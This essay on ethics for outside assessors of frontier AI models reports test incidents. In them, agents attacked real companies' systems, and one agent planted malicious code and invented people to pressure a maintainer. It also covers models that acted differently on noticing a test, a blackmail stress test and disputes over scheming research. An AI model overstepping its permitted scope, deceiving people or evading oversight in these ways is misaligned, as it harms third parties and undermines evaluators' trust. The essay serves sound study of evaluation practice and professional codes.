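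A week later Irregular published *Addressing Recent Incidents*, which sets out findings and corrective measures and announces a white paper on running such tests securely. Irregular attributed the clash of names to "human oversight" and argued that the cases were not materially separate incidents because they came from a single evaluation scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared cause doesn't make several break-ins one incident. The post gave no total or dates. Irregular also said it had no evidence that any customer's systems had been breached. Woodward thought this was probably true but potentially misleading, because the customers were the AI developers and the models had broken into other people's systems.

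Irregular has a point about the common cause. For weeks the public read about four developers losing control of four models, which is a different problem from one badly configured supplier. But only Irregular could have corrected that account early. Even if it owed its clients confidentiality, it could have published the number of break-ins and what the models did without naming a developer or a victim.

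Semafor reported that Irregular has since cut off internet access for the models it tests. But according to CyberScoop, the company maintains that testing a model's abilities fully requires some internet access.

### The British tests

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) deliberately gave models internet access. Between 25 and 28 July it tested seven models on two mock networks, with the developers' filters off, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. Their instructions named the networks they could attack and some systems they could not, but OpenAI notes that the instructions had no rules for using the open internet.

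UK AISI found that an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people online to pressure the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The institute noticed unusual data transfers on the third day after the tests began and contained the activity within about an hour.

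UK AISI gave a far better account than Irregular did. It notified the affected people and platforms, counted the 19 actions, named the models, gave times and promised an independent review. But the institute had made a riskier choice, and someone unconnected with the test stopped the worst attack. Its spokesperson told The Record that the investigation had found no harm, but the maintainer still had to deal with what UK AISI itself called "sustained, potentially harmful activity directed at real people" (quoted in CyberScoop).

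Testers have good reason to allow some internet access, since a model that can't look anything up may seem weaker than it is. They could get much of that realism from copies of websites, or from a short list of approved sites, with a person watching who can stop the run. Written limits also help, but they are weak protection on their own. In four of Anthropic's runs, the model recognised that it had reached a real company and carried on anyway.

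Assessors should also check their past tests for evidence that agents hacked third parties. By the end of August, METR (2026) had done an initial scan of its own evaluations and found none.

### Competence

The usual duty to turn down work beyond one's skill is hard to apply to these tests. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told The Indian Express that nobody knows how to contain these models, "let alone how to safely test" them. If she is right, enforcing that duty strictly would stop all testing of dangerous abilities, and developers might release the models untested.

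A more workable rule would require assessors to be able to limit the damage when a test goes wrong. Someone who is brilliant at designing hacking exercises but can't monitor them is not competent to run them on the newest models. OpenAI has said it will review how it and its outside testers agree on scope, internet access, lowered safeguards, monitoring, conditions for stopping and whom to notify after an incident. Before starting, an assessor should have the agreed terms on each of these in writing, along with the name of the person who approved switching the safeguards off. If the developer won't agree to terms, the assessor should decline the job.

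### Dangerous knowledge

Some tests are hazardous even if nothing leaks. SecureBio asks developers for versions of their models without safety filters to measure the models' knowledge of biology. The better such a test works, the more likely it is to produce instructions nobody should have. Assessors can often avoid this by testing separate steps or harmless substitutes, and by stopping once they have enough evidence for a conclusion.

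SecureBio withholds hazardous material from its reports. It decides what is hazardous by checking a list of topics that models should refuse to discuss, or by consulting academics, civil society and governments. Consultation is the better safeguard in unclear cases, because a researcher with a striking result has a personal reason to publish it. SecureBio also tells readers whether the omissions materially affect its conclusions. This duty applies equally whether the assessor or the developer removes the material. SecureBio reserves the right to decline an evaluation if protections against misuse are inadequate.

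Testers also owe discretion to people their tests have harmed. Anthropic planned to publish a lightly redacted transcript of the malicious-software case but withheld other transcripts to protect the organisations involved.

Evaluators still have to store the material they withhold. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public AI models, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A small non-profit that holds dangerous test results is a tempting target, so it should keep as few as it can and delete the rest.

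### The people who do the testing

Red-teamers may spend their days getting a model to describe child abuse, torture or suicide, and then reading what it writes. Content moderators read similar material, and in 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to moderators in the United States who said the work had damaged their mental health. Much less is known about the effects on red-teamers. Sachin Pendse and colleagues argued in *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) that red-teaming carries an additional strain, because red-teamers have to play the attacker and think up the harmful requests themselves.

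An organisation that hires red-teamers should tell them what they will see before they accept the work, limit the hours they spend on the worst material and pay for counselling that it cannot monitor. Red-teamers should be able to refuse a topic without losing pay. This matters most for contractors, because an organisation can stop hiring them without having to dismiss them. Confidentiality agreements need an exception so that red-teamers can talk to a therapist about the work. Software can do some of the work of provoking harmful outputs and reading them, but people still have to check a sample.

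### Why finding no danger doesn't prove safety

An assessor who runs a safe test may still claim more than it shows. Suppose a model fails, by giving dangerous help, on a fraction *p* of harmful requests. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent requests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 300 requests and a failure rate of 1%, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An assessor who sees no failures in 300 requests can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, the limit after *n* requests without a failure is roughly 3/*n*. Sending 30 questions ten times each gives weaker evidence than sending 300 different ones, because answers to the same question tend to be alike.

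The calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble those the model will get from real users, but assessors rarely know whether they do. Developers often give assessors only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, according to a researcher quoted by NPR, so assessors can try only a few of the methods an attacker might use over months.

Weak elicitation is another reason for caution. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, for instance by rewording instructions or giving it more time to reason. If an evaluator does this badly, a capable model can get a low score.

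Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement that models are becoming so aware of their situation that it is getting harder to evaluate them in settings where they believe nobody is watching or controlling them. In the break-ins at real companies, models made the opposite mistake and attacked real systems that they took to be part of a test. One model took the date on the computers, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged.

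Evaluations can still support useful conclusions. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current AI systems do not game their tasks to pursue a very long-term goal. This narrow claim about current systems is much easier to defend than a claim that they are safe.

### The dispute over scheming

Assessors can exaggerate danger too. In July 2025 researchers at UK AISI criticised studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly does things its developers or users don't want. They wrote that many relied on anecdotes, lacked hypotheses and control conditions, and drew exaggerated conclusions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* They compared this work to 1970s studies in which researchers, excited by the idea of talking to apes, read too much into chimpanzees' use of signs.

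In a well-known Anthropic experiment, researchers gave models access to an invented person's emails, which revealed that he was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Some models threatened to expose the affair. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, said the team had closed off the model's other options one by one and wanted a demonstration "as shockingly harmful as possible".

Several researchers defended the field. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research felt the critics had grouped his work with weaker studies, although they had praised the control condition in one of his papers. Sören Mindermann, who co-wrote the blackmail study, said the criticisms apply more selectively than a quick reading suggests. The critics themselves had written that not every criticism applied to every paper. Mindermann also argued that rapid, less rigorous exploration is still necessary because models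 change so quickly. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said the team had made clear throughout that the study was a stress test, and that researchers were not necessarily to blame for misreadings.

Both sides can be right, because they defend different claims. A demonstration is enough to show that a model can blackmail someone under certain conditions. To say how likely this is, or why it happens, researchers need controls, such as the same emails without the planned shutdown. Hubinger is right that researchers don't write the headlines, but a team that sets out to shock people should expect alarming ones, and can put the main limitation in the same sentence as the result.

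The problem extends beyond safety research. Harry Mayne of Oxford and colleagues, including researchers at UK AISI, reviewed 445 AI evaluations and found that papers often failed to define their concepts and claimed more than their evidence supported.

Readers could make similar mistakes with the 2026 incidents. UK AISI attributed 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions it reported to one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, but readers can't rank the models from this without knowing how many runs each one had. Anthropic observed that only its newest model stopped after identifying its target as real, and suggested that more advanced models may respond better. It rightly added that three incidents in three different scenarios couldn't establish this.

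### What the July 2026 guidance asks for

Ten governments' institutes and bodies, including those of the United States, Britain, the European Union and Japan, have published advice aimed at outside evaluators. International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is the network's first best-practice document, UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains. It asks evaluators to define exactly what they measure and what they leave out, before they begin. Among other things, they should then:

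- report the uncertainty in their results;
- record the version of the model, its settings and whether its safeguards were on;
- report any signs that the model recognised the test, and discuss what these mean for the result;
- keep full logs and read transcripts, because an average score can hide cheating, refusals and technical faults.

The guidance also tells evaluators to use separate questions for improving their methods and for the final score. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for the first purpose and the rest for the second. An evaluator who keeps adjusting the instructions until the model does well on one set of questions learns little about how it would do on others.

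These are good rules, and a code could require assessors to follow them or explain why they had not. But they mainly cover automatically graded tests of capability that others have already designed. The document excludes red-teaming, tests of what models tend to do, and most of the issues particular to AI agents, which caused the trouble in July. It also excludes the interpretation of results, which is where overclaiming happens, so an evaluator could follow all the rules and still call a model safe without enough evidence.

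### A claim the evidence allows

Suppose a developer pays an assessor to test a new model for two weeks. The assessor has access only through an interface that keeps the safeguards on and hides the model's reasoning. The assessor sends 600 different requests for help with cyberattacks, and the model gives substantial help with none of them, but 30 of its answers include a remark that it may be in a test. The developer wants to announce that the model has been "independently tested and found safe".

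The assessor should refuse to endorse this wording. "Independently" hides that the developer paid for the test and chose the form of access. "Tested" suggests a general examination, but the assessor looked at only one kind of misuse. "Found safe" states a conclusion that nobody reached. By the 3/*n* rule, 600 requests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.5%. If users send 100,000 such requests a day, as many as 500 could succeed.

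The assessor could instead agree to this statement:

> In ten working days, the assessor sent 600 different requests for help with cyberattacks to a pre-release version of the model, with its safeguards on. The model did not substantially help with any of them. For requests like these, the result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.5%. In 30 answers, the model wrote that it might be in a test, so it may behave differently in ordinary use. The assessor did not test the model without safeguards, as an agent or for any other kind of harm, and draws no conclusion about whether it is safe to release. The developer paid for the test and set the terms of access.

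A fair version short enough for an advertisement would be "In a two-week test that we paid for, the model gave no substantial help with 600 requests for cyberattacks. The test did not assess the model's overall safety." If the developer finds this unattractive, it can give the assessor more time and better access, or leave the test out of its advertising.

The assessor also needs a contractual right to approve any public use of its name, and should publish its own account in case the developer shortens the statement anyway. Where disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's so that nobody takes its findings out of context. It also issues corrections if it finds errors or changes its mind.

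## What the codes of neighbouring professions cover and miss

Accountants, security testers, engineers and inspectors also judge things that other people depend on, and AI assessors could borrow their rules. Four situations from the field give a fair test of how well the borrowed rules would work:

- The developer is also the assessor's business partner, as Anthropic is Accenture's.
- An assessor under a confidentiality agreement learns that a developer's agents can switch off their own monitoring, and the developer does nothing about it.
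- The test could harm strangers, as Irregular's hacking exercises did.
- Nobody has agreed what a model must do to pass.

### How accountants look for threats

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes a code that professional bodies around the world adopt or use as the basis for their own. One of them, the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), reproduces the 2025 edition of the IESBA code in *The Chartered Certified Accountants' Code of Ethics and Conduct* (2026).

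The code has five principles. Integrity means being straightforward and honest, and objectivity means not letting bias, conflicts of interest or undue influence affect one's judgement. The others are professional competence and due care, confidentiality, and professional behaviour, which includes obeying the law and doing nothing to discredit the profession.

Principles this general would suit almost any occupation. The more useful part is a procedure for situations that no specific rule covers. Accountants look for anything that threatens their compliance with a principle and judge how serious it is. If it is too serious, they remove the cause, apply a safeguard or turn down the work. A threat is acceptable if a reasonable and informed third party would probably conclude that the accountant still complies. The code lists five kinds of threat, which are easy to translate to AI:

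- **Self-interest:** the assessor has something to gain or lose, such as next year's contract.
- **Self-review:** the assessor has to judge its own earlier work, for example a monitoring system it helped to design.
- **Advocacy:** the assessor promotes the client's position so strongly that it stops being objective, which could happen to a firm that sells the client's models.
- **Familiarity:** after long or close contact, the assessor becomes too sympathetic to the client.
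- **Intimidation:** real or perceived pressure deters the assessor from acting objectively, such as a hint that someone else will get to test the next model.

The list is useful because people who check for conflicts of interest tend to think of money first. METR takes no fees from Anthropic, but its embedded staff face a familiarity threat. Accountants address this threat by rotation, so the partner who leads the audit of a public-interest entity, such as a listed company, must leave after seven years and stay away for five. American rules set the limit at five years for listed companies. Both limits are too long for embedded assessors, who may become friends with the developer's staff within months.

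### Security testers, engineers and inspectors

CREST is an international body that accredits security-testing companies, which look for weaknesses in clients' systems by breaking into them with permission. CREST's *Code of Conduct* (2024) for companies requires them to act in the client's best interests at all times, and CREST can suspend or expel a company that breaks the code. CREST's separate *Code of Conduct* (2025) for individual consultants requires them to follow the policies of the member company they work for and holds them accountable for their actions. By contrast, ISC2's code for the individual security professionals it certifies lists protecting society ahead of serving the people who pay them.

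The *Code of Ethics for Engineers* of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) sets a clearer order of priorities. Its first canon is to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public", and its fourth is to act as the client's faithful agent.

Inspection bodies and laboratories follow international standards instead of a code of ethics. ISO/IEC 17020 covers bodies that inspect things such as lifts and pressure vessels, and ISO/IEC 17025 covers testing and calibration laboratories. Both require impartiality and competence, and an accreditation body visits to check. The standards bind the organisation more than the individual, so an inspector who changes employers does not keep the same duties, as an engineer would.

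### When the developer is a business partner

Accountants have the strictest rule on partnerships. The international code forbids close business relationships with an audit client, such as marketing the client's products, unless the relationship is insignificant to both sides. The same rule applies to assurance work other than financial audits. An accounting firm in Accenture's position would therefore have to give up either its partnership with Anthropic or the assessment. The code does not bind Accenture, which is no longer part of an accounting firm.

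*The Auditor-General's Code of Ethics*, from New Zealand's Office of the Auditor-General, sets a stricter test than the international code. The international test is whether an informed outsider would be likely to conclude that something has compromised the auditor. In New Zealand, it is enough that the outsider *might* conclude this, and the outsider is assumed to have only public information. The New Zealand code also rejects internal separation as a remedy, so under it Accenture could not solve the problem by keeping Faculty's evaluators apart from the people who sell Claude. An assessor with a secret contract would probably fail the test too, since outsiders cannot see the terms that might reassure them. Most of today's assessors would find the test very hard to satisfy, but a developer could make it much easier by publishing the contract.

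American accountants use a similar threats-and-safeguards procedure, and have recently applied it to a situation that resembles AI assessment. Some auditors who examine companies' data controls have business arrangements with firms that sell software to help those companies prepare. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* warns about contract terms that give the software firm influence over the audit. These include deadlines that ignore the auditor's judgement of how much evidence is needed, a right to observe the audit, charges for access to evidence and non-disparagement clauses. If safeguards cannot reduce the threat, the auditor should decline the work or end it.

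In that case the pressure comes from a supplier, but in AI it comes from the client, which makes it harder to resist. SecureBio had four business days to test OpenAI's Astra, and developers have discussed whether their employees should observe embedded teams. An AI code could use the American list almost unchanged as a checklist for contracts.

Security testers have weaker rules on partnerships. CREST requires objectivity and independence from relationships that "might be taken to impair objectivity", which could cover a sales partnership. But its specific rule on conflicts of interest is about conflicts between the tester and the client. Accenture and Anthropic both profit when Claude sells, so their interests largely agree, and the people at risk are outsiders. Testing companies must also disclose an interest in products they recommend, but only to the client, and Anthropic would already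 know about the partnership.

The NSPE code requires engineers to disclose any known or potential conflict that could influence their judgement or appear to, but it does not ban the partnership. It also has a valuable rule on public statements. An engineer who makes a technical statement paid for by an interested party must first identify that party and reveal any interest of their own. Under this rule, Accenture would have to begin any public statement about Claude's safety by disclosing that it sells Claude.

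The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 sorts inspection bodies into types by their independence. A type A body cannot belong to an organisation that designs, makes, supplies, uses or maintains the items it inspects, but a type C body can if it separates the inspectors' responsibilities from the rest of the business. Accenture could at best be type C, because it sells products it would test. This is a sensible compromise for a field with few assessors, since Accenture could do the work and readers could still see that it is less independent than METR. Readers would have to learn what the letters mean, though, so it would be clearer to print "sells the product it tests" on the cover of a report.

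### When a grave finding is confidential

In the second situation, the developer has ignored the assessor's warning, but running the agents is legal.

Accountants may disclose confidential information if the client agrees or if they have a legal or professional duty or right to do so. Their right to report a client's lawbreaking doesn't help AI assessors. ACCA's edition of the code also recognises that following a rule might occasionally be against the public interest, and encourages an accountant in that position to consult a professional or regulatory body, which AI assessors don't have yet.

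The accountants' rule on integrity is more helpful. Accountants must not knowingly be associated with information they believe is materially misleading, and if they discover that they have been, they must take steps to dissociate themselves. Under this rule, an AI assessor would have to withdraw her name if the developer advertised her review of the monitoring.

CREST's code for companies is the most restrictive. Testers may not disclose anything about a client or the results of an assignment to any third party without the client's approval, unless the law, a regulator or the owner of a testing scheme obliges them to. If the client overrules their advice and this would cause danger or loss for the client, they must set out the likely consequences in writing, but only to the client. These rules make sense in ordinary security testing, where a finding is usually a way to break into the client's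 systems. Publishing it would help attackers, and the client suffers most if it ignores the advice. With badly monitored AI agents, however, much of the danger falls on people other than the client.

The exception for scheme owners could be useful. A government could set up an AI testing scheme and require assessors to report every serious finding to it. Developers in the scheme would know about this requirement before they gave an assessor access, and the assessor would not have to decide alone whether to break a promise of confidentiality.

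NSPE's rule that engineers must notify the authorities when someone overrules them about a danger is the strongest of the four. The confidentiality rule in the same part of the code makes an exception for disclosures the code requires. A later section repeats the ban on disclosing clients' affairs but omits the exception, so an engineer who reports a danger has to rely on the code's principle that public safety is paramount. NSPE found that all but a handful of engineering societies explicitly address disclosing concerns to authorities.

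Two details would cause trouble in AI. The duty applies when someone overrules the engineer, but a developer can ignore a warning for months without overruling it, by saying that it is looking into the matter. A code for assessors should treat silence after a stated deadline as a refusal. The phrase "such other authority as may be appropriate" is clear for a bridge, where a building department can close the road, but unclear for an AI agent that runs only inside the company.

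The ISO/IEC standards require legally enforceable promises of confidentiality. A laboratory may release information when the law requires it or the contract allows it, and it normally has to tell the customer. The standards have no general exception for public danger, so unless the law requires disclosure, a laboratory may warn the public only if its contract allows it.

### When a test could harm outsiders

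Of the four professions, only security testing routinely involves attacking systems, and it has the best rules for doing so. CREST requires a company to document the full scope of every assignment, including exclusions and restrictions, and to define what happens if the work departs from the plan. It also recommends a risk assessment before the work starts. Testing firms also ask for written permission. On NCC Group's *Example authorisation form*, which cites computer-misuse laws in Australia, Singapore and Japan, the client lists the internet addresses and web applications the tester may attack.

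These precautions would have helped in the Irregular case, but might not have prevented it. A human tester who reaches an address that is not on the form knows to stop, but Claude sometimes carried on after recognising that its target was real. A signed form limits what a tester is allowed to do, but an AI agent chooses its own steps after the client has signed. A red-teamer would therefore need a technical barrier that blocks every address not on the form, and would need to test it before starting the agent.

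CREST also requires companies to take responsible corrective action when problems arise, even if this goes beyond what they are responsible for. Anthropic did much the same after the break-ins.

But CREST's confidentiality rule, read literally, would stop a tester who accidentally broke into a stranger's system from telling the stranger without the client's approval, unless the law required it. The stranger is a third party, and the break-in is arguably a result of the assignment. CREST presumably did not intend this restriction. An AI code should state explicitly that an assessor may always tell victims what happened to them and what they need to do, without waiting for the developer.

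The NSPE code requires engineers to put public safety first, which clearly covers strangers, and to accept only work they are competent to do. But it gives no procedure for a dangerous test. The accountants' code offers even less, only due care and a general duty to consider other people's interests, because checking a company's accounts rarely damages other people's systems. ISO/IEC 17020 requires documented instructions for inspecting safely. That requirement was designed for physical inspections, such as those inside boilers, but AI evaluators could usefully copy the practice of writing such instructions.

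### When nobody has agreed what counts as a pass

Accountants who give assurance judge something against criteria. New Zealand's Office of the Auditor-General lists generally accepted or agreed criteria among the components of assurance work, along with the assurer's independence from what is being judged. Frontier AI has no equivalent of accounting standards. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria exist for auditing these systems.

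Evaluators can still reach some conclusions, because international assurance standards let practitioners use criteria developed for a particular engagement, if these are suitable and readers can see them. The criteria can come from the developer's own commitments, as when METR examined Anthropic's claim that it had not reached a threshold it had set for itself. But a developer can set itself an easy criterion, so an evaluator who reports that a company met its own standard also needs to say whether the standard was any good. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to define their own metrics and criteria for success. They also recommend registering these before the results are known, which stops either side from changing them afterwards.

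CREST requires companies to devise an "acceptance strategy" that fairly shows they have met the requirements of the assignment. This establishes whether the tester did the job the client ordered, such as attacking a website for two weeks, but not whether the website is secure.

The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) lets engineers approve only documents that conform to applicable standards. When no standard applies, this rule could be read as forbidding all approvals or as restricting none. Another rule allows public technical opinions founded on knowledge of the facts and competence in the subject. For AI, it would be sensible to permit such opinions but forbid the word "approved" until an applicable standard exists.

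Laboratories have the most precise rules on validating test methods and handling uncertainty. The 2017 edition of ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory that invents a test method to validate it by showing that it works for its intended use. If the laboratory says that something meets a specification, it also needs a decision rule, which sets out how it takes uncertainty into account.

The choice of decision rule can change the verdict. Suppose an evaluator and a developer agree that a model passes if it gives dangerous help with fewer than 1% of harmful requests. The evaluator sends 300 independent requests and sees one failure, a rate of 0.33%. The model passes under a rule based only on the observed rate. But the evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 1.6%, so the model fails under a rule that requires this upper limit to be under 1%. Either rule may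 be reasonable, depending on how bad a failure would be, but the evaluator has to choose one before seeing the result and state it alongside any reported pass.

ISO/IEC 17020 gives inspectors more freedom, since they can assess an item against specific requirements or, using professional judgement, against general ones. This freedom would suit many AI audits, but a general requirement such as "adequate monitoring" leaves plenty of room for the wishful interpretation that Moore and colleagues found in their experiments.

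### The four codes compared

| | Accountants | Security testers | Engineers | Inspectors and laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The developer is a business partner** | Forbidden unless insignificant to both sides | Permitted if the tester stays objective; disclosure to the client | Permitted with disclosure, including in paid public statements | Forbidden for type A inspectors; others must control the risk |
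| **A grave finding is confidential** | Disclosure only with consent or a legal or professional duty or right; must dissociate from misleading information | Disclosure forbidden without consent, unless the law, a regulator or a scheme owner requires it | Must notify the client and an appropriate authority if overruled and life or property is in danger | Disclosure only if the law or contract provides for it |
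| **The test could harm outsiders** | Nearly silent | Must document scope and plan for deviations; should assess risks; silent on telling victims | Public safety comes first; silent on procedure | Inspectors need written safety instructions; otherwise nearly silent |
| **No agreed criteria for a pass** | No assurance without suitable criteria, which may be written for the engagement | Must agree how to show that the assignment is complete; silent on whether the system is safe | May give an informed opinion; unclear whether they may approve | Must validate new methods and state a decision rule |

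No one profession's rules would be enough. An assessor who followed only the security testers' rules would plan a hacking test well but keep its worst result secret, while one who followed only the engineers' rules would report the danger but have no instructions for running the test.

### The 15% rule

Accountants also have a numerical test for dependence on a client. In ACCA's edition, it applies when a public-interest audit client accounts for more than 15% of a firm's total fees for two consecutive years. Before issuing its opinion for the second year, the firm must consider whether a review by an outside accountant would sufficiently reduce the threat from this dependence, and arrange one if so. It must also tell the people who govern the client about the dependence, and disclose it publicly if the client does not. After five consecutive years over the limit, the firm must resign.

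The 15% figure applies to financial audits. For other assurance work, which is closer to an AI audit, the code treats heavy dependence on one client as a threat but gives no percentage. AI assessors who used the 15% figure would therefore be applying it by analogy.

If an assessor audits all six frontier developers for equal fees and has no other income, each developer supplies 16.7% of the assessor's income, which is above the 15% threshold. After five years, the assessor would have to drop all of them. A seventh client paying the same fee would reduce each share to 14.3%. But if one developer pays twice as much as each of the others, its share with seven clients is 25%, and the assessor needs 13 clients to bring it below 15%.

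Fees from other work would also help an assessor stay under the limit. If six developers pay $1 million each, an extra $670,000 from elsewhere brings each developer's share just under 15%. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an audit lasting several months with deep access might cost $1 million or more. At $1 million, a firm that did one such audit a year for its only developer client would need about $5.7 million in other fees. If the developer also barred the firm from working for competitors, a restriction developers and evaluators have discussed, those fees would have to come from outside frontier AI.

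These numbers may mean that the rule does not fit AI assessors. Accountants can choose among thousands of clients, and a 16.7% share of fees is not much different from 14.3%. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields typically set the limit at 10% or 15%. They suggest that AI may need a higher one, because frontier developers are by definition few, but do not propose a figure. A 20% limit would allow an assessor with five equal clients. Accountants' own limits also vary. For clients that are not public-interest entities, the limit is 30% over five years, which a firm with four equal clients would meet. According to ICAEW's *Fee dependency limits*, new firms in Britain can exceed a 15% limit for up to two years when they audit certain unlisted companies, if an outsider reviews the work.

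The other reading is that the rule works and the market is unsafe. Losing one of six clients who pay equal fees costs an assessor two months' income a year, whatever the limit is. A higher limit would make more assessors compliant without making any less afraid of losing a client. Even seven clients may offer less protection than the percentage suggests, because frontier developers talk to each other and could all avoid an assessor with a reputation for harsh reports. In the earlier example based on DeAngelo's reasoning, concealment stopped being profitable only at 17 clients.

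The second reading is the better diagnosis, but its remedy, resigning after five years, doesn't suit AI. If METR and a few others had to resign, developers might have nobody competent to replace them. The accountants' code lets a firm stay on for a compelling reason, such as a lack of alternative firms, provided that a regulatory or professional body agrees and outside reviews continue. AI currently has no body that could give that agreement.

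A code for assessors could therefore keep 15% as a trigger but change the consequences. An assessor over the limit would have to disclose the share in every report and have someone from another organisation review the work, starting in the first year. Forced resignation could wait until there are enough assessors. The review would be of little value unless the developer let the reviewer see confidential evidence, which it may resist.

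The definition would also have to change, because the accountants' rule counts only fees. If a non-profit receives $19 million in donations and $1 million in fees from a single developer, that developer provides 100% of its fees but only 5% of its income. METR would score zero even though it uses companies' models for free. Counting all income and the market value of free model use would be fairer, but no percentage can capture the value of being given access at all.

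### What AI assessors can borrow

Some rules would work for AI assessors without changes. These include the accountants' five threats and their procedure for dealing with them, their ban on audit fees that depend on the outcome, and their duty to explain the limits of the work. Security testers' written scopes, engineers' disclosures in paid statements and laboratories' decision rules would also work as they are. The engineers' duty to report violations of their code by others in the profession would work once there is a professional body to receive the reports.

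Other rules need amending when a client's product can harm many people outside the company. CREST's written warning about danger to the client should cover danger to anyone, and should go beyond the client if the client ignores it. Evaluators should disclose conflicts of interest to readers as well. Embedded staff should rotate much sooner, perhaps after a year, though a small organisation may not have enough people for this. When a model does the attacking, technical controls need to enforce the limits of its permission.

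A few of these rules would do harm if AI assessors adopted them. CREST forbids companies from publishing anything "derogatory" to CREST, to the dignity of the industry or to an individual. A similar rule for AI assessors could have stopped a member from publishing Bak-Coleman's criticism of how evaluators are funded. NSPE bars engineers in private practice from reviewing another engineer's work for the same client without that engineer's knowledge, unless the other engineer has left the job. This rule is courteous, but a similar one for AI assessors could prevent surprise checks, which may be the best way to find out whether an assessor's measurements are accurate. Assessors should be free to criticise each other's work as long as they are truthful.

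Several problems in AI assessment have no real counterpart in the four codes. Accountants would recognise fear of losing access as a threat, but they rarely need special rules for it because the law often guarantees their access. British company law, for example, gives auditors the right to see a company's books at any time. The codes also treat confidential information mainly as the client's property, so they give little guidance to an evaluator whose own test has produced instructions for a weapon.

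An AI model can also change its behaviour when it detects a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them, but engineers had deliberately programmed them to do so. An AI model may do it without anyone at the developer intending or noticing it. A laboratory's duty to validate its methods is a good starting point, but assessors would have to work out for themselves how to validate a test that the model may recognise.

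## How consulting and programme evaluation justified codes of their own

People in three other occupations came from several professions and found that no existing code described their work. Management consultants advise organisations on how to operate, and many of the first were engineers or accountants. Healthcare ethics consultants help patients, families and hospital staff with hard decisions, such as whether to stop life support, and come from medicine, nursing, law, philosophy or chaplaincy. Programme evaluators judge whether public schemes work, such as whether a training course gets people into jobs. Most learned their methods in fields like psychology, education or economics. All three occupations wrote their own codes, with very different results.

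### Management consulting

The Association of Consulting Management Engineers, which historians usually date to 1929, was a trade body for American consulting firms. *Appendix. Primary and Secondary Archival Sources Consulted* lists its 1955 *Guide to Professional Practice* and a 1957 statement of the knowledge that professional consultants needed. The Institute of Management Consultants followed in 1968, to promote "excellence and ethics" in consulting, according to IMC USA's *Become a Certified Management Consultant (CMC®)*. It certifies individual consultants rather than representing firms.

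The institute's present code, IMC USA's *Code of Ethics* (2005), has 15 promises. Its stated purpose is to help members stay professional and treat clients, colleagues and the public ethically. Members promise to take only work they are competent to do and to agree the scope and fees beforehand. They also promise to avoid conflicts of interest, tell the client at once about any that arise, and offer to withdraw if their objectivity may suffer. An ethics committee can discipline members who break the code, but consultants can work without joining the institute.

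Members promise to report dangerous or illegal behaviour to the authorities, but only "if within the scope of my engagement". This condition would be risky for AI assessors to copy, because an AI developer usually sets the scope and could exclude the duty to report before the work starts.

Marvin Bower, who led McKinsey from 1950 to 1967, set standards through the firm rather than an institute. He had come from the law firm Jones Day and wanted McKinsey to have the standing of a leading law practice. He taught consultants to put the client's interests before the firm's income, keep clients' affairs secret, tell clients unwelcome truths and refuse unnecessary work. McKinsey also borrowed lawyers' vocabulary, calling jobs "engagements". But these were house policies, and consultants need no licence to practise, so a consultant who broke them could not be struck off as a lawyer can be for breaking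 the profession's rules.

The historian Christopher McKenna considers this typical of the field. He says in *Consulting* magazine's *The Bookshelf* (2006) that for consultants, "the corporation is professional, not the individual". Bower and other founders seemed content to leave the matter unresolved. A licensing body could have kept out competitors, but it would also have set standards of practice, and clients could then have sued consultants for falling short of them. An unlicensed consultant can say that the client was free to reject the advice. McKenna writes in his dissertation, *The World's Newest Profession*, that consultants were still calling themselves an emerging profession at the end of the twentieth century.

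British consultants tried harder to become a profession in the traditional sense. *Failed Professionalization and Management Consultancy's Image Problem* (Muzio, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2024) follows two bodies, the Management Consultancies Association for firms and the Institute of Management Consultants for individuals. In the 1960s the association admitted only firms that had been in Britain for at least five years and had enough qualified staff, and it restricted advertising. In the 1970s the institute introduced an ethical code, disciplinary procedures and a compulsory exam.

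The large firms gradually lost interest. PA, the largest consultancy in Britain, temporarily left the association in a dispute over advertising, and McKinsey refused to engage with either body. As the two bodies competed for corporate support, each loosened its rules to keep up with the other. The institute scrapped its exam in the 1980s, and the association dropped its advertising ban in the 1990s.

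In the 1990s the association also changed the promise in its code from "independent" advice to "objective" advice. Muzio and colleagues connect the code's revisions to the business models of the IT and accounting firms the association wanted as members. A firm that sells software can sincerely believe its advice to buy that software is objective, but it can hardly call the advice independent. If a code for AI assessors made the same change, Accenture could comply while continuing to sell Claude.

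Muzio and colleagues suggest, tentatively, that these weak institutions contributed to consultants' poor reputation. *The failure of consulting professionalism?* (2016), a study of the British institute's archives, argues that the institute's project drifted into a hybrid form rather than failing. For AI assessors, the order of events matters more than whether the project is called a failure. The strict rules came first and did not last once the biggest employers stopped supporting them.

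### McKinsey, Purdue and the FDA

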